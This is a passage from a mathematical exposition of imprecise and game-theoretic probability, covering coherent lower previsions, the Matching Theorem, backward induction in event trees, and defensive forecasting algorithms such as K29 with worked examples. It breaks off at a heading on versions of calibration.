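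For the coin, Forecaster will pay up to 0.4 for a ticket on heads at any node. She will also pay up to 0.4 for a ticket on tails, since this amounts to selling heads at 0.6. These commitments also imply a price for a ticket that pays 1 if exactly one of the first two flips is heads. She has agreed to buy a ticket on tails for 0.4 if the first flip is heads, and a ticket on heads for 0.4 if the first flip is tails. One of these purchases will go ahead, and in either case she gains 0.6 if there is exactly one head and loses 0.4 otherwise. This is the same as buying the new ticket for 0.4, so the rules require her to be willing to buy it at that price.

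The Marginal Extension Theorem covers all such combinations. Choose one acceptable gamble at each node, and let $G$ be Forecaster's total gain from the gambles along the path that Reality takes. Then there is a smallest coherent set of gambles on whole paths that includes all her local commitments. It consists of every gamble that pays at least as much as some such $G$ on every path. Her highest buying price for $X$ at the start is therefore

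$$\underline P(X)=\sup\{\alpha:\ X-\alpha\ge G\ \text{on every path, for some choice of gambles}\}.$$

Because the set is the smallest possible, these are the most cautious prices that are consistent with her local beliefs.

The main requirement is that combining the gambles cannot leave Forecaster with a total that might lose and cannot gain. If the total might lose, some path has a first node where her chosen gamble might lose. By rule 1, that gamble might also gain, so Reality has a move there that gives her a gain. At every later node, Reality has a move on which she loses nothing. At least one path therefore ends in a profit.

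The theorem assumes a fixed limit on the number of moves. If Reality can have infinitely many options at a node, the theorem also requires a fifth rule. This rule covers any set of nodes such that every path passes through exactly one of them. If, for each node in the set, Forecaster accepts a given gamble conditional on reaching that node, she must also accept the gamble unconditionally.

This formula closely resembles Shafer and Vovk's definition of the lower price, and the Matching Theorem makes the connection exact. For every coherent protocol there is a tree of local beliefs with the same upper and lower prices at every node before the end, and for every tree of local beliefs there is a coherent protocol that matches it in the same way. To construct the protocol from the beliefs, let Skeptic's possible bets at each node be the gambles that Forecaster has agreed to accept there, with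 the signs reversed because Skeptic loses whatever Forecaster gains. Choosing one of these gambles at each node is then the same as choosing a strategy for Skeptic, and $-G$ is Skeptic's total gain.

The other direction needs a small adjustment. A coherent protocol can still offer Skeptic a bet that might gain and cannot lose, as long as Reality has a move that makes it pay exactly nothing. Forecaster's side of that bet breaks rule 1. De Cooman and Hermans therefore add a tiny payment in Forecaster's favour to each bet. Because the number of moves is bounded, they can make the total as small as they like, so the prices do not change.

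Theorems about betting games now also apply to Walley's person. For example, de Cooman and Hermans prove a law of large numbers about Forecaster's confidence in her own prices. Suppose she is willing to buy a ticket on heads for 0.4 at every flip. Over $N$ flips, her lower probability that she will not lose more than $\epsilon$ per ticket on average is at least

$$1-e^{-N\epsilon^2/4}.$$

With 5,000 flips and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is more than 0.99999. So if she is willing to pay 0.4 each time, she is committed to offering very long odds that at least 30 per cent of the flips will be heads.

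### Working backwards

The formula for $\underline P(X)$ still involves a search over every choice of gambles. De Cooman and Hermans avoid the search by working back from the ends of the tree, as Pascal did with the interrupted game. They trace the method to Christiaan Huygens, who probably drew the first probability tree for a case of the same problem.

At the nodes just before the end, the local forecast alone determines the price of $X$. These prices then serve as the payoffs one step earlier, and the calculation continues in this way back to the root. For the coin, the lower price of a gamble that is worth $a$ after heads and $b$ after tails is

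$$\min\{0.4a+0.6b,\ 0.6a+0.4b\}.$$

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if three flips all land heads. After two heads, its lower price is 0.4. After one head, the next flip will make that lower price either 0.4 or 0, so the lower price is $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. At the start, it is $0.4\times0.16=0.064$. Taking the maximum instead of the minimum at each step gives an upper price of $0.6^3=0.216$. The ticket depends on a single event, but one step back the calculation treats it as a gamble that pays 0.4 or 0, which is another reason to work with gambles.

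After a first head, the ticket on "exactly one head in two flips" pays only if the second flip is tails, so its lower price is 0.4. After a first tail, it pays only if the second flip is heads, and its lower price is again 0.4. The lower price at the start is therefore 0.4, the same as when Forecaster combined the two purchases. Similarly, the upper price is 0.6.

The same bounds come from choosing a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 at every node, calculating the ordinary expectation, and taking the smallest and largest results over all possible choices. Trying the two end points at each node is enough, but ten flips have 1,023 nodes and so $2^{1023}$ combinations. Working backwards takes one small calculation per node. If the payoff depends only on the number of heads, nodes with the same number of flips and heads can share a calculation, which reduces the total to 55 calculations.

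Working backwards also saves a lot of computation for Markov chains. Suppose the probability that a machine works tomorrow is between 0.7 and 0.9 if it works today, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is broken. Each step back requires only two new numbers, one for each state, so the work grows in proportion to the number of days. For a machine that works now, the probability of working in three days is between 0.475 and 0.825. As the number of days grows, the bounds approach 0.4 and 0.8, whatever state the machine starts in.

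### Probabilities that depend on the past

The bounds for exactly one head may look too wide, because a coin with the same probability of heads $p$ on both flips gives exactly one head with probability $2p(1-p)$. For $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, this is between 0.48 and 0.50.

The tree gives wider bounds because it lets the probability depend on what has already happened. The lower bound of 0.4 corresponds to a coin that tends to repeat its last result, so that the probability of heads is 0.6 after a head and 0.4 after a tail. The upper bound corresponds to a coin that tends to alternate. Both coins' probabilities stay within Forecaster's interval at every node.

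| Event | Probability may depend on history | One unknown, constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads in three flips | 0.064 to 0.216 | 0.064 to 0.216 |
| Exactly one head in two flips | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Exactly two heads in three flips | 0.256 to 0.504 | 0.288 to 0.432 |

The bounds for three heads are the same in both columns because the extreme cases use the same bias for every flip. For the other two events, Reality can push the probability further by changing the bias between flips.

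Miranda gives a similar comparison with two urns, each containing a red ball, a green ball and a third ball that is either red or green. Someone draws one ball from each urn. If the third balls may differ in colour, the probability of drawing red and then green is between 1/9 and 4/9. If they are the same unknown colour, the probability is exactly 2/9, since it is either $\tfrac23\times\tfrac13$ or $\tfrac13\times\tfrac23$.

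In another example, the colour of the first ball determines which of two other urns supplies the second. Each of these contains two green balls, one red ball and two of unknown colour, so the probability of a green second ball is between 2/5 and 4/5 either way. Learning the first colour does not change these bounds, but it may change the true probability, because the two unknown balls could be red in one urn and green in the other.

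For a coin with a fixed bias, the bounds from the tree are valid but wider than necessary. If the bias might drift or depend on earlier flips, the narrower bounds in the last column are unjustified.

### Information that does not follow the tree

Working backwards gives exactly the right bounds when Forecaster states her beliefs one step at a time, in the order she will learn the outcomes. De Cooman and Hermans use an urn with red, green and blue balls to show what can happen otherwise. A person is willing to bet on each colour at rates up to 1/4, so the distributions that agree with her judgements give each colour a probability of at least 1/4, and her lower probability for green is 1/4.

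Suppose a colour-blind observer will first tell her whether the ball is blue. If it isn't, her lower probability for green becomes 1/3, the value given by probabilities of 1/2 for red and 1/4 each for green and blue. Working backwards, we would replace the ticket on green with a gamble that pays 1/3 if the ball is not blue and 0 if it is. Her lower probability for "not blue" is 1/2, so this gamble has a lower price of $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac16$, less than the 1/4 she was willing to pay.

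The calculation combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. "Not blue" has probability 1/2 only if red and green have probability 1/4 each, and in that case green has probability 1/2, not 1/3, once blue is ruled out. The original judgements link the two steps, and separate forecasts at each step lose that link. If Forecaster had started from those separate forecasts, 1/6 would have been the correct lower price, because she would never have made the direct judgement of 1/4.

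The conditional price of 1/3 follows from what Walley calls the generalised Bayes rule. For an event $B$ with positive lower probability, the rule sets the price $c$ so that buying $X$ for $c$, with the purchase cancelled unless $B$ happens, has a lower prevision of 0. Buying the ticket on green conditionally at $c=\tfrac13$ gains $-\tfrac13$ for red, $\tfrac23$ for green and 0 for blue. The smallest expectation of this gain is $-\tfrac16+\tfrac16=0$, when red has probability 1/2.

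The loss can be much greater. Walley imagines two coin tosses, each known to be fair, that may depend on one another in any way. For example, somebody might place the second coin to match the first, or to show the opposite side. The probability that the first toss is heads is exactly 1/2. But if we see only the second toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever side the second shows. Working backwards from those conditional bounds would give a lower price of 0 for a ticket that is worth exactly 1/2.

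Under the conditions of the theorem, the lower price from working backwards is never above the direct one, so it is safe to pay. But it can be too low, so someone who relies on it may turn down good trades or treat a question as open when her own judgements already settle it.

### What a price means, and when it applies

The Matching Theorem equates the prices in the two theories, but the theories interpret them differently. For Walley, a lower prevision describes how much a person is willing to pay. In *A new understanding of subjective probability and its generalization* (Gillett, Scherl and Shafer, 2003), prices measure a person's uncertainty if she is convinced that no strategy for exploiting them would make her very rich in the long run.

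A person can hold one of these attitudes without the other. A cautious person may refuse to bet on a coin at even odds, especially against a stranger who might know more about it, and still be convinced that she has no way to get rich at those odds. Shafer argues that Ville's principle, the betting form of Cournot's principle, expresses the second attitude.

The difference also affects what happens when forecasts go wrong. Suppose Forecaster buys 5,000 tickets on heads at 0.4, and only 20 per cent of the flips are heads. She loses 0.2 per ticket. By de Cooman and Hermans's law of large numbers, her own prices gave this result an upper probability of at most about $2\times10^{-22}$. Calculating that bound requires only the prices at the nodes Reality reached. Under Walley's rules, she has lost a lot of money but was never inconsistent, like the forecaster who predicted rain every day in a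 desert. The result does refute her forecasts under Cournot's principle.

The theories can also disagree about when a conditional price applies. Suppose that on Monday morning Forecaster's price for a ticket on rain on Tuesday, given rain on Monday, is 0.4. De Cooman and Hermans distinguish three readings:

- On the contingent reading, she will buy the ticket now for up to 0.4, and gets her money back if Monday is dry.
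- On the updating reading, 0.4 is the most that she now thinks she should pay after learning that it rained on Monday and nothing else.
- On the dynamic reading, 0.4 is the most she will actually pay on Monday night if it has rained.

De Cooman and Hermans adopt Walley's updating principle, which equates the contingent and updating prices. The dynamic price may well differ, because by Monday night Forecaster will also know how heavily it rained and how the barometer moved, and she may simply have changed her mind.

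Gillett and colleagues argue that their interpretation justifies Walley's principle when a person anticipates the new information exactly. If Skeptic makes a conditional bet at 0.4 on Monday morning, the result is the same as waiting for Monday's rain and then betting at 0.4. So if no strategy for conditional bets can make Skeptic rich, neither can betting at the same price on Monday night, provided Skeptic has learned nothing else that helps. Shafer calls this condition a judgement of irrelevance. Because people rarely anticipate exactly what they will learn, Gillett and colleagues also propose a weaker principle, which they consider more useful for planning.

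De Cooman and Hermans praise the paper but object that this argument seems to confuse the updating reading with the dynamic one. They have a point on their definitions, because Walley's principle relates two prices that Forecaster holds on Monday morning, whereas the argument is about whether a price will still be good on Monday night. But people who use conditional probabilities usually want to know whether the price will still be good. Walley's principle gives them no reason to keep using the old price once the information has arrived, while the betting argument gives one and makes its assumptions explicit.

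Forecaster must also specify more for the tree than for the game. As de Cooman and De Bock point out, she must decide in advance what she would forecast after every possible history. Skeptic can test her without these advance decisions, but the global bounds depend on them. If Forecaster has committed to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for the first flip but has not decided what to announce for the second, the bounds on the probability of exactly one head in two flips are 0 and 1.

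### Endless games and continuous time

De Cooman and Hermans proved the Matching Theorem only for games with a bounded number of moves. Some simple questions, like how long the coin will take to land heads, have no such bound. For endless games, Shafer and Vovk implicitly use stronger rules than the ones above, so their lower prices can be higher than those implied by Walley's rules alone.

*Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) studies endless games with finitely many possible outcomes at each step. It uses a slightly weaker version of Shafer and Vovk's axioms for the local forecasts and proves that this version is equivalent to Walley's coherence plus a continuity condition that matters only for payoffs that can be infinite. Someone who accepts Walley's rules for bounded gambles can therefore use these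 local forecasts without adopting a different idea of rationality.

They also prove that the global prices behave well under several kinds of limit, which lets us reach an endless game through finite ones. To find the expected wait for the first head, first count any wait longer than $n$ flips as $n$. Working backwards then gives an upper price of

$$\frac{1-0.6^n}{0.4},$$

which is about 2.48 for $n=10$ and approaches 2.5 as $n$ grows. The lower price approaches $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. The continuity results of T'Joens and colleagues ensure that these limits are the correct prices for the full wait, even though the wait itself has no upper limit.

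Erreygers extends the idea to continuous time with the imprecise Poisson process. For a switchboard that receives between 2 and 3 calls an hour, the expected wait for the next call is between 20 and 30 minutes. The process has no memory, because a trader who restarts a strategy at any moment faces the same prices for future calls as at the beginning. Erreygers also proves that traders can work backwards from a later time to an earlier one, for bounded payoffs that depend on the number of calls at finitely many fixed times.

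Between those times, the upper price at each instant uses whichever of the two rates gives the higher expected payoff, given the count so far and the time left. For example, the probability of exactly one call in the next hour is between about 0.14 and 0.30, compared with about 0.15 to 0.27 if the rate were constant but unknown. The upper bound of 0.30 corresponds to a rate that stays at 2 for the first 36 minutes, rises to 3 if there has been no call by then, and drops back to 2 as soon as one arrives.

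## Defensive forecasting: choosing forecasts that a known bettor cannot beat

In the games so far, Skeptic sees the price before choosing a bet. Suppose Forecaster learns in advance how Skeptic would bet at every possible price. Forecaster can then look for a price at which that bet wins nothing. Vovk and colleagues presented this idea, called defensive forecasting, at a workshop on artificial intelligence and statistics in 2005.

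For outcomes of 0 or 1, round $n$ now goes as follows:

1. Reality announces a signal $x_n$.
2. Skeptic announces a continuous function $S_n$, where $S_n(p)$ is the number of tickets Skeptic will buy if the price is $p$.
3. Forecaster announces the price $p_n$.
4. Reality announces the outcome $y_n$.

Skeptic's capital changes by $S_n(p_n)(y_n-p_n)$ in round $n$. Skeptic reveals only the current round's function, $S_n$, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. In this version, Skeptic may go into debt.

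### The theorem and its proof

**Theorem.** Forecaster has a strategy that prevents Skeptic's capital from ever rising, whatever Skeptic and Reality do.

**Proof.** A continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 cannot change sign without passing through zero. So $S_n$ is zero somewhere, or always positive, or always negative.

- If $S_n(p)=0$ for some $p$, Forecaster announces that $p$. Skeptic buys nothing, and the capital stays the same.
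- If $S_n$ is always positive, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for each ticket, and a ticket never pays more than 1.
- If $S_n$ is always negative, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic sells tickets for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

In each case $S_n(p_n)(y_n-p_n)\le0$ for both possible outcomes. ∎

For example, a Skeptic who thinks the right probability is 0.7 might buy $0.7-p$ tickets at price $p$, which means selling when the price is above 0.7. Forecaster then announces 0.7, so Skeptic neither buys nor sells. If Skeptic instead buys one ticket at any price, Forecaster announces 1, and Skeptic cannot profit.

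The proof needs continuity. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket at any price below $\tfrac12$ and sells one at any other price. This function jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, so Reality can make Skeptic win every round. A well-known counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid is based on this. In the lecture slides *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, Vovk (2006) lists two "cheats" that avoid this problem. One is to consider only continuous strategies, and the other is to let Forecaster randomise.

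Vovk defends the continuity assumption by citing Brouwer's principle that computable functions are always continuous. The assumption is also reasonable in practice, because Skeptic can exploit a jump at $\tfrac12$ only by distinguishing $\tfrac12$ from every number just below it, and nobody who reads forecasts to a limited number of decimal places can do that.

To randomise against the jumping strategy, Forecaster can toss a fair coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.5, while Reality has to choose the outcome before seeing the result of the toss. Skeptic's average gain is then

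$$\tfrac12(y-0.499)-\tfrac12(y-0.5)=0.0005,$$

whichever outcome Reality picks. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives the randomised method from the continuous one by smearing out Skeptic's jumps. The forecasts that Forecaster randomises among can be as close together as desired, and Forecaster never needs more of them than there are possible outcomes.

### From a law of probability to an algorithm

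The theorem is useful when Skeptic's strategy is a good test. In the betting game, proving a law of probability means constructing a strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the law fails. If that strategy is continuous, Forecaster can choose forecasts that keep Skeptic from getting rich, so the law must hold for the forecasts and outcomes, even if Reality tries to break it. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous strategy.

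However, defending against strategies that test the law of large numbers gives disappointing forecasts. Against the one-sided strategy, which always buys $\epsilon K_{n-1}$ tickets, Forecaster announces 1 every time, so the average outcome never exceeds the average forecast. Against the two-sided strategy, which has a buying account and a selling account, with a very small $\epsilon$, Forecaster announces 1 if the outcomes so far add up to more than the forecasts, and 0 if they add up to less. The absolute total error never exceeds 1, but Forecaster expresses certainty every time.

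This strategy is limited because the stake does not depend on the price. A more demanding Skeptic might suspect that forecasts near 0.7 are too low and bet only when Forecaster announces one. Let $I(p)$ be a continuous bump that equals 1 at 0.7 and falls to 0 a short distance away on either side. Skeptic buys $\epsilon I(p)K_{n-1}$ tickets. The earlier proof of the law of large numbers still works, but it now applies only to rounds with forecasts near 0.7.

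To run many such tests together, Skeptic divides the initial capital among separate accounts and adds up their stakes. A finite sum of continuous functions is continuous, so Forecaster can still find a price that keeps the total from rising. Suppose there are 100 equal accounts, a buying and a selling account for each of fifty bumps. Each starts with 0.01 and can never go into debt. Since the total never exceeds 1, no account can ever grow by more than a factor of 100. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 1,000 forecasts at the top of the bump, the average error on those rounds is at most

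$$\frac{\ln 100}{0.1\times1000}+0.1\approx0.146$$

in either direction. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a tighter limit once enough forecasts have accumulated. Forecasts with small errors near every value are approximately calibrated.

Mixing also shows how defensive forecasting relates to Bayesian averaging. Suppose two accounts make the likelihood-ratio bets described earlier, one with capital 2 and a probability of 0.9, the other with capital 1 and a probability of 0.3. Their combined stake is

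$$2\times\frac{0.9-p}{p(1-p)}+1\times\frac{0.3-p}{p(1-p)},$$

which is zero at $p=(2\times0.9+1\times0.3)/3=0.7$. Forecaster's defensive price is thus the average of the two opinions, weighted by capital. A Bayesian who started with weights proportional to the accounts' initial capital would announce the same number every round, because both the weights and the capitals grow in proportion to the probability that each opinion gave to the outcomes. Vovk and colleagues describe their method as dual, in a sense, to prediction with expert advice, in which a forecaster mixes other forecasters' strategies. In defensive forecasting, the mixture consists of strategies for Skeptic. Kosoy's market of gamblers, who bet on behalf of partial hypotheses, rests on a related idea.

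### The K29 algorithm

Keeping track of a hundred accounts is unnecessary, because their stakes simplify when $\epsilon$ is tiny. Write $e_i=y_i-p_i$ for the error in round $i$. The buying account for bump $I_j$ multiplies its capital by $1+\epsilon I_j(p_i)e_i$ in each round, so if it started with 1 it now has approximately

$$1+\epsilon\sum_{i<n}I_j(p_i)e_i .$$

The selling account has the same expression with a minus sign. At price $p$, one buys and the other sells $\epsilon I_j(p)$ tickets per unit of its capital. The ones cancel, leaving a combined stake of

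$$2\epsilon^2 I_j(p)\sum_{i<n}I_j(p_i)e_i .$$

Adding up over all the bumps, and dropping the constant factor because it does not affect where the stake is zero, gives

$$S_n(p)=\sum_{i<n}K(p,p_i)(y_i-p_i),\qquad K(p,q)=\sum_j I_j(p)I_j(q).$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two forecasts are. Forecaster looks for a $p$ at which the past errors cancel when weighted by how close each past forecast was to $p$. If no such $p$ exists, Forecaster announces 1 or 0, depending on the sign of $S_n$. Vovk and colleagues call this method K29, after Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers.

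If the bumps are bell curves of width $\sigma$, spread densely over the interval, the kernel is approximately proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p-q)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.01$, an error made at a forecast 0.01 away from $p$ has weight 0.78, and one made 0.05 away has weight 0.002.

**Four rounds by hand.** A simpler kernel is $K(p,q)=1+pq$, which uses the constant 1 and the forecast in place of bumps. $S_1$ is zero everywhere because there are no outcomes yet, so Forecaster can choose any first forecast, say $\tfrac12$. Suppose the first three outcomes are 1, 0 and 1.

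| Round | $S_n(p)$ | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Change in Skeptic's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | $\tfrac12+\tfrac14p$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3/4 |
| 3 | $-\tfrac12-\tfrac34p$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 |
| 4 | $\tfrac12-\tfrac34p$ | 2/3 | 0 or 1 | −2/3 or 1/3 | 0 |

The error of $\tfrac12$ in round 1 contributes $(1+\tfrac12p)\times\tfrac12$ to the next stake. This is positive at every price, so Forecaster announces 1. The miss in round 2 adds $-(1+p)$, which makes the stake negative at every price, so Forecaster announces 0. The miss in round 3 adds 1. The stake is now positive at low prices and negative at high ones, so Forecaster announces $\tfrac23$, where the stake is zero.

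Every forecast follows from two running totals, the sum of the errors and the sum of each error times its forecast, with no estimate of how Reality behaves. After three rounds the totals are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac34$, the two coefficients in the last row.

The kernel can also compare signals, so that errors from rounds with similar signals count for more. In the repeated bits, the signal is a free bit and the outcome is its copy. Let the kernel be 1 if two rounds have the same free bit and 0 otherwise. When a free bit of 1 first appears, there are no relevant errors, and Forecaster can announce $\tfrac12$. The copy is 1, leaving an error of $\tfrac12$. The next time the free bit is 1, the stake is positive at every price, so Forecaster announces 1 and is right. This adds no error, so the total stays at $\tfrac12$ and Forecaster is right after every later 1 too. By the same reasoning, Forecaster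 announces 0 and is right after every free bit of 0 except the first.

Under the exact copying rule, Forecaster therefore makes at most two uncertain forecasts and is right from then on, however Reality picks the free bits. But this depends on choosing a kernel that makes the right comparison. If the copies were noisy, Forecaster would usually announce 0 or 1 when the correct probability was 0.1 or 0.9. A better kernel for the noisy rule would compare forecasts as well as free bits.

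In a 2005 simulation, Vovk and colleagues compared K29, using the bell-curve kernel with $\sigma=0.01$, with Laplace's rule of succession. They found each zero of $S_n$ by halving the interval ten times, which locates it to within about a thousandth. On 1,000 random bits with equal chances of 0 and 1, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable forecasts.

They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecast fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, it started to climb but paused around 0.5, roughly the frequency of ones in the original random bits. Laplace's rule weights all past outcomes equally, so its forecast was still about 0.25 after the thousand zeros and only about 0.5 after the thousand ones. The example shows that the two methods can behave very differently despite agreeing on the random bits, but a single artificial sequence does not establish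 that K29 is generally better.

In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, Vovk later added a correction, $\tfrac12K(p,p)(1-2p)$, to the stake. The correction pulls the forecasts towards one half and halves the guaranteed limit on the errors. Vovk also proves that Reality has a strategy that makes the errors at least as large as the sharpest form of the new limit, so no forecasting method can guarantee a lower one.

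### Forecasting as bookkeeping

The tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) presents the method without Skeptic, as a way of correcting past mistakes. Forecaster first chooses a vector-valued function $F(x,p,y)$ of the signal $x$, the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, and then aims to keep its average over $T$ rounds close to zero.

Let $V_t$ be the sum of the vectors up to round $t$, and $F_t$ the vector from round $t$. Expanding the square gives

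$$\|V_t\|^2=\|V_{t-1}\|^2+2\langle F_t,V_{t-1}\rangle+\|F_t\|^2,$$

where $\langle F_t,V_{t-1}\rangle$ is the dot product. Forecaster chooses $p_t$ so that this product is at most zero for every possible outcome, which means that the new vector never points in the direction of the accumulated error. If no vector is longer than $M$, the squared length of the sum grows by at most $M^2$ per round, and so

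$$\left\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T F_t\right\|\le\frac{M}{\sqrt T}.$$

K29 is the case $F=(y-p)\,\Phi(x,p)$, where $\Phi$ is a list of features and the kernel is the dot product of two such lists. The condition on $p_t$ then becomes $(y-p_t)S_t(p_t)\le0$, which is the condition that Skeptic cannot gain. In Perdomo and Recht's procedure for finding such a price, Forecaster announces 1 if $S_t(1)\ge0$. If not, Forecaster announces 0 if $S_t(0)\le0$. If neither holds, $S_t$ changes sign between 0 and 1, and a binary search finds the crossing. Twenty halvings locate it to within a millionth, and an approximate answer is good enough.

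In the simplest case, $F=y-p$ and Forecaster only wants the average forecast to match the average outcome. Forecaster starts with 0, then announces 1 whenever the sum of the errors is positive and 0 otherwise. For the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the sum of the errors after each round is 1, 1, 0, 1. The sum always equals the latest bit, so Forecaster just repeats the last bit. (Perdomo and Recht write the rule with 1 as the forecast when the sum is exactly zero. Their bound still holds then, but the forecasts no longer copy the bits.)

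The general bound gives an average error of at most $1/\sqrt T$ here, but the actual error is at most $1/T$. After 10,000 rounds, the sum of the forecasts and the sum of the outcomes differ by at most 1. If the bits were tosses of a fair coin, and a forecaster who knew this always announced $\tfrac12$, the two sums would typically differ by about 50. But if the bits alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, repeating the last bit is wrong every time.

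A longer list of features rules out this failure. With the features 1 and $p$, which give the kernel $1+pq$ from the worked example, the bound also limits

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(y_t-p_t)^2-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Tp_t(1-p_t)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(1-2p_t)(y_t-p_t).$$

The first term is the average squared error, and the second is the expected value it would have if each outcome were a coin toss with the announced probability. The two differ by at most $\sqrt{10/T}$, or 0.1 after 1,000 rounds. For a forecaster who was certain and wrong every time, the difference would be 1. On alternating bits, the forecasts made with this kernel instead slowly approach one half.

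Perdomo and Recht prove a general version of this result. Suppose that, for a quantity $f(x,p,y)$, the difference $f(x,p,1)-f(x,p,0)$ is a weighted sum of the features with fixed weights. Then the average of $f$ over the actual outcomes will be within a constant times $1/\sqrt T$ of its expected average if Forecaster's probabilities were true. To meet two goals at once, Forecaster can combine their features into one list, which amounts to adding their kernels. The result covers only quantities for which the difference is such a sum, so the choice of features determines which tests the forecasts are guaranteed to pass.

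### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, a forecast is a probability distribution and Skeptic can bet on each outcome separately, so Forecaster can no longer decide what to do from the sign of a single stake. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues solve this by treating forecasts and outcomes as points in space.

With three outcomes, let each outcome be a corner of a triangle. A forecast $f$ is then a point in the triangle, closer to the corners with higher probability. Skeptic's bet at $f$ is an arrow $S(f)$, and Skeptic gains the dot product $\langle S(f),y-f\rangle$ if the outcome is $y$. This gain is positive when the arrow from $f$ to $y$ makes an angle of less than 90° with $S(f)$, so Forecaster needs a point $f$ where no outcome satisfies this condition.

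To find one, start at any forecast $f$, move along the arrow to $f+S(f)$, and then go to the nearest point of the triangle. If $S$ is continuous, this procedure is a continuous map from the triangle to itself, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees a forecast $f^*$ that the map leaves where it was. There are two ways this can happen:

- The arrow at $f^*$ has length zero, so Skeptic does not bet.
- The point $f^*$ is on the edge and the arrow points straight out of the triangle, so no point of the triangle, and in particular no outcome, lies further in that direction.

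Skeptic cannot gain in either case. For a yes-or-no outcome, the triangle shrinks to the interval from 0 to 1, and the two cases become those of the original proof. The argument also works for infinitely many outcomes that form a suitably bounded set, even in infinitely many dimensions. K29 also carries over, with total errors that grow no faster than a multiple of $\sqrt n$.

This proof shows that a suitable forecast exists but not how to find it quickly. Binary search works only in one dimension, and Vovk and colleagues left open how to find forecasts efficiently in higher dimensions.

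### Levin's lemma

The idea of a forecast that passes a given test on every outcome is older than the betting version. In 1976 Leonid Levin, a member of Kolmogorov's school, proved a result about probability measures on whole sequences. Vovk states it in *Predictions as statements and decisions* using a test $t(\omega,P)$, a non-negative number that is large when the sequence $\omega$ looks implausible under the measure $P$. The average of $t(\omega,P)$ under $P$ must be at most 1 for every $P$, so $t$ behaves like the final capital of a Skeptic who started with 1. The test must also be lower semicontinuous, which means that its value at a point may drop below the values nearby but may not jump above them.

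Levin's lemma is that for every such test, there is a measure $P$ with

$$t(\omega,P)\le1\quad\text{for every sequence }\omega .$$

Vovk proves this with Ky Fan's minimax theorem. In the proof, Forecaster picks $P$ and an opponent picks a measure $Q$ to generate the sequence. The opponent's score is the average of $t(\omega,P)$ under $Q$. This score is at most 1 when $Q$ equals $P$, so by the theorem there is some $P^*$ for which it is at most 1 whatever $Q$ the opponent picks. The opponent can pick a $Q$ that puts all its probability on a single sequence, so $t(\omega,P^*)$ is at most 1 for every sequence.

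Levin's own proof, which Vovk's 2007 paper reproduces, is easier to picture. In the triangle of forecasts for three outcomes, we give each outcome a colour, and we paint a forecast with that colour if Skeptic would not gain from the outcome. Skeptic's bet cannot have a positive average under the forecast, so Skeptic must fail to gain from at least one outcome to which the forecast gives a positive probability. Each corner therefore has the colour of its own outcome, each point on a side has the colour of at least one of that side's two corners, and each point inside has at least one of the three colours. By a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, some point has all three colours, and Forecaster announces it.

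Levin's lemma applies even to a universal test, which is at least as powerful, up to a constant factor, as every other test in a broad class. It then gives a "neutral" measure, under which every sequence counts as random. Péter Gács proved that under his definition of a test, neutral measures are not computable, even in a weak sense.

Akimichi Takemura found the round-by-round version in 2004, and Vovk also credits him with the theorem for yes-or-no outcomes. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster made a similar discovery that year, independently of Levin. Playing one round at a time lets Forecaster defend against one computable strategy instead of a universal test, and the signals still need no probabilities.

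### Forecasting selected quantities only

The geometric argument also works if Forecaster prices only a few functions of the outcome, $g_1(y),\ldots,g_m(y)$, instead of giving a full distribution. Each outcome becomes the point $g(y)=(g_1(y),\ldots,g_m(y))$. The forecast $f$ is a point in the smallest closed convex set that contains these points, and Skeptic's gain is $\langle S(f),g(y)-f\rangle$. If the points are bounded and $S$ is continuous, the same theorem provides a forecast from which Skeptic cannot gain.

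Vovk and colleagues show that the theorem covers the earlier game with a priced mean $m$ and variance $v$ if the outcome $y$ is bounded, because the game is equivalent to pricing $y$ and $y^2$. If $y$ can be any number from 0 to 1, the outcomes become the points $(y,y^2)$ on a curve, and the allowed forecasts fill the region between the curve and the straight line joining its ends. This means that $v$ must lie between 0 and $m(1-m)$. Outside that range, Skeptic could win any amount without risk.

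Every forecast in the allowed region is consistent with at least one probability distribution, and usually with many, but Forecaster does not have to choose among them. For example, a mean of $\tfrac12$ and a variance of $\tfrac1{12}$ fit both a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and a distribution that gives equal probability to just two values, about 0.21 and 0.79.

Forecasting less than a full distribution can also make the forecasts much easier to calculate. In the earlier game with outcomes 0, 1 and 2, finding a full distribution requires a search over a triangle, but a forecast of the mean alone is a number between 0 and 2. Forecaster looks in that interval for a number that makes Skeptic's stake zero. If there is none, Forecaster announces 2 when the stake is always positive and 0 when it is always negative. Binary search is enough for any single bounded quantity, however many outcomes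 there are.

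## What passing chosen tests does and does not show

Defensive forecasting lets Forecaster pass any continuous test that Skeptic discloses, whatever Reality does. How much a pass shows therefore depends on the test. The usual test of probability forecasts is calibration, which has several versions, and a forecaster can pass the weakest while being wrong every time.

### Three versions of calibration

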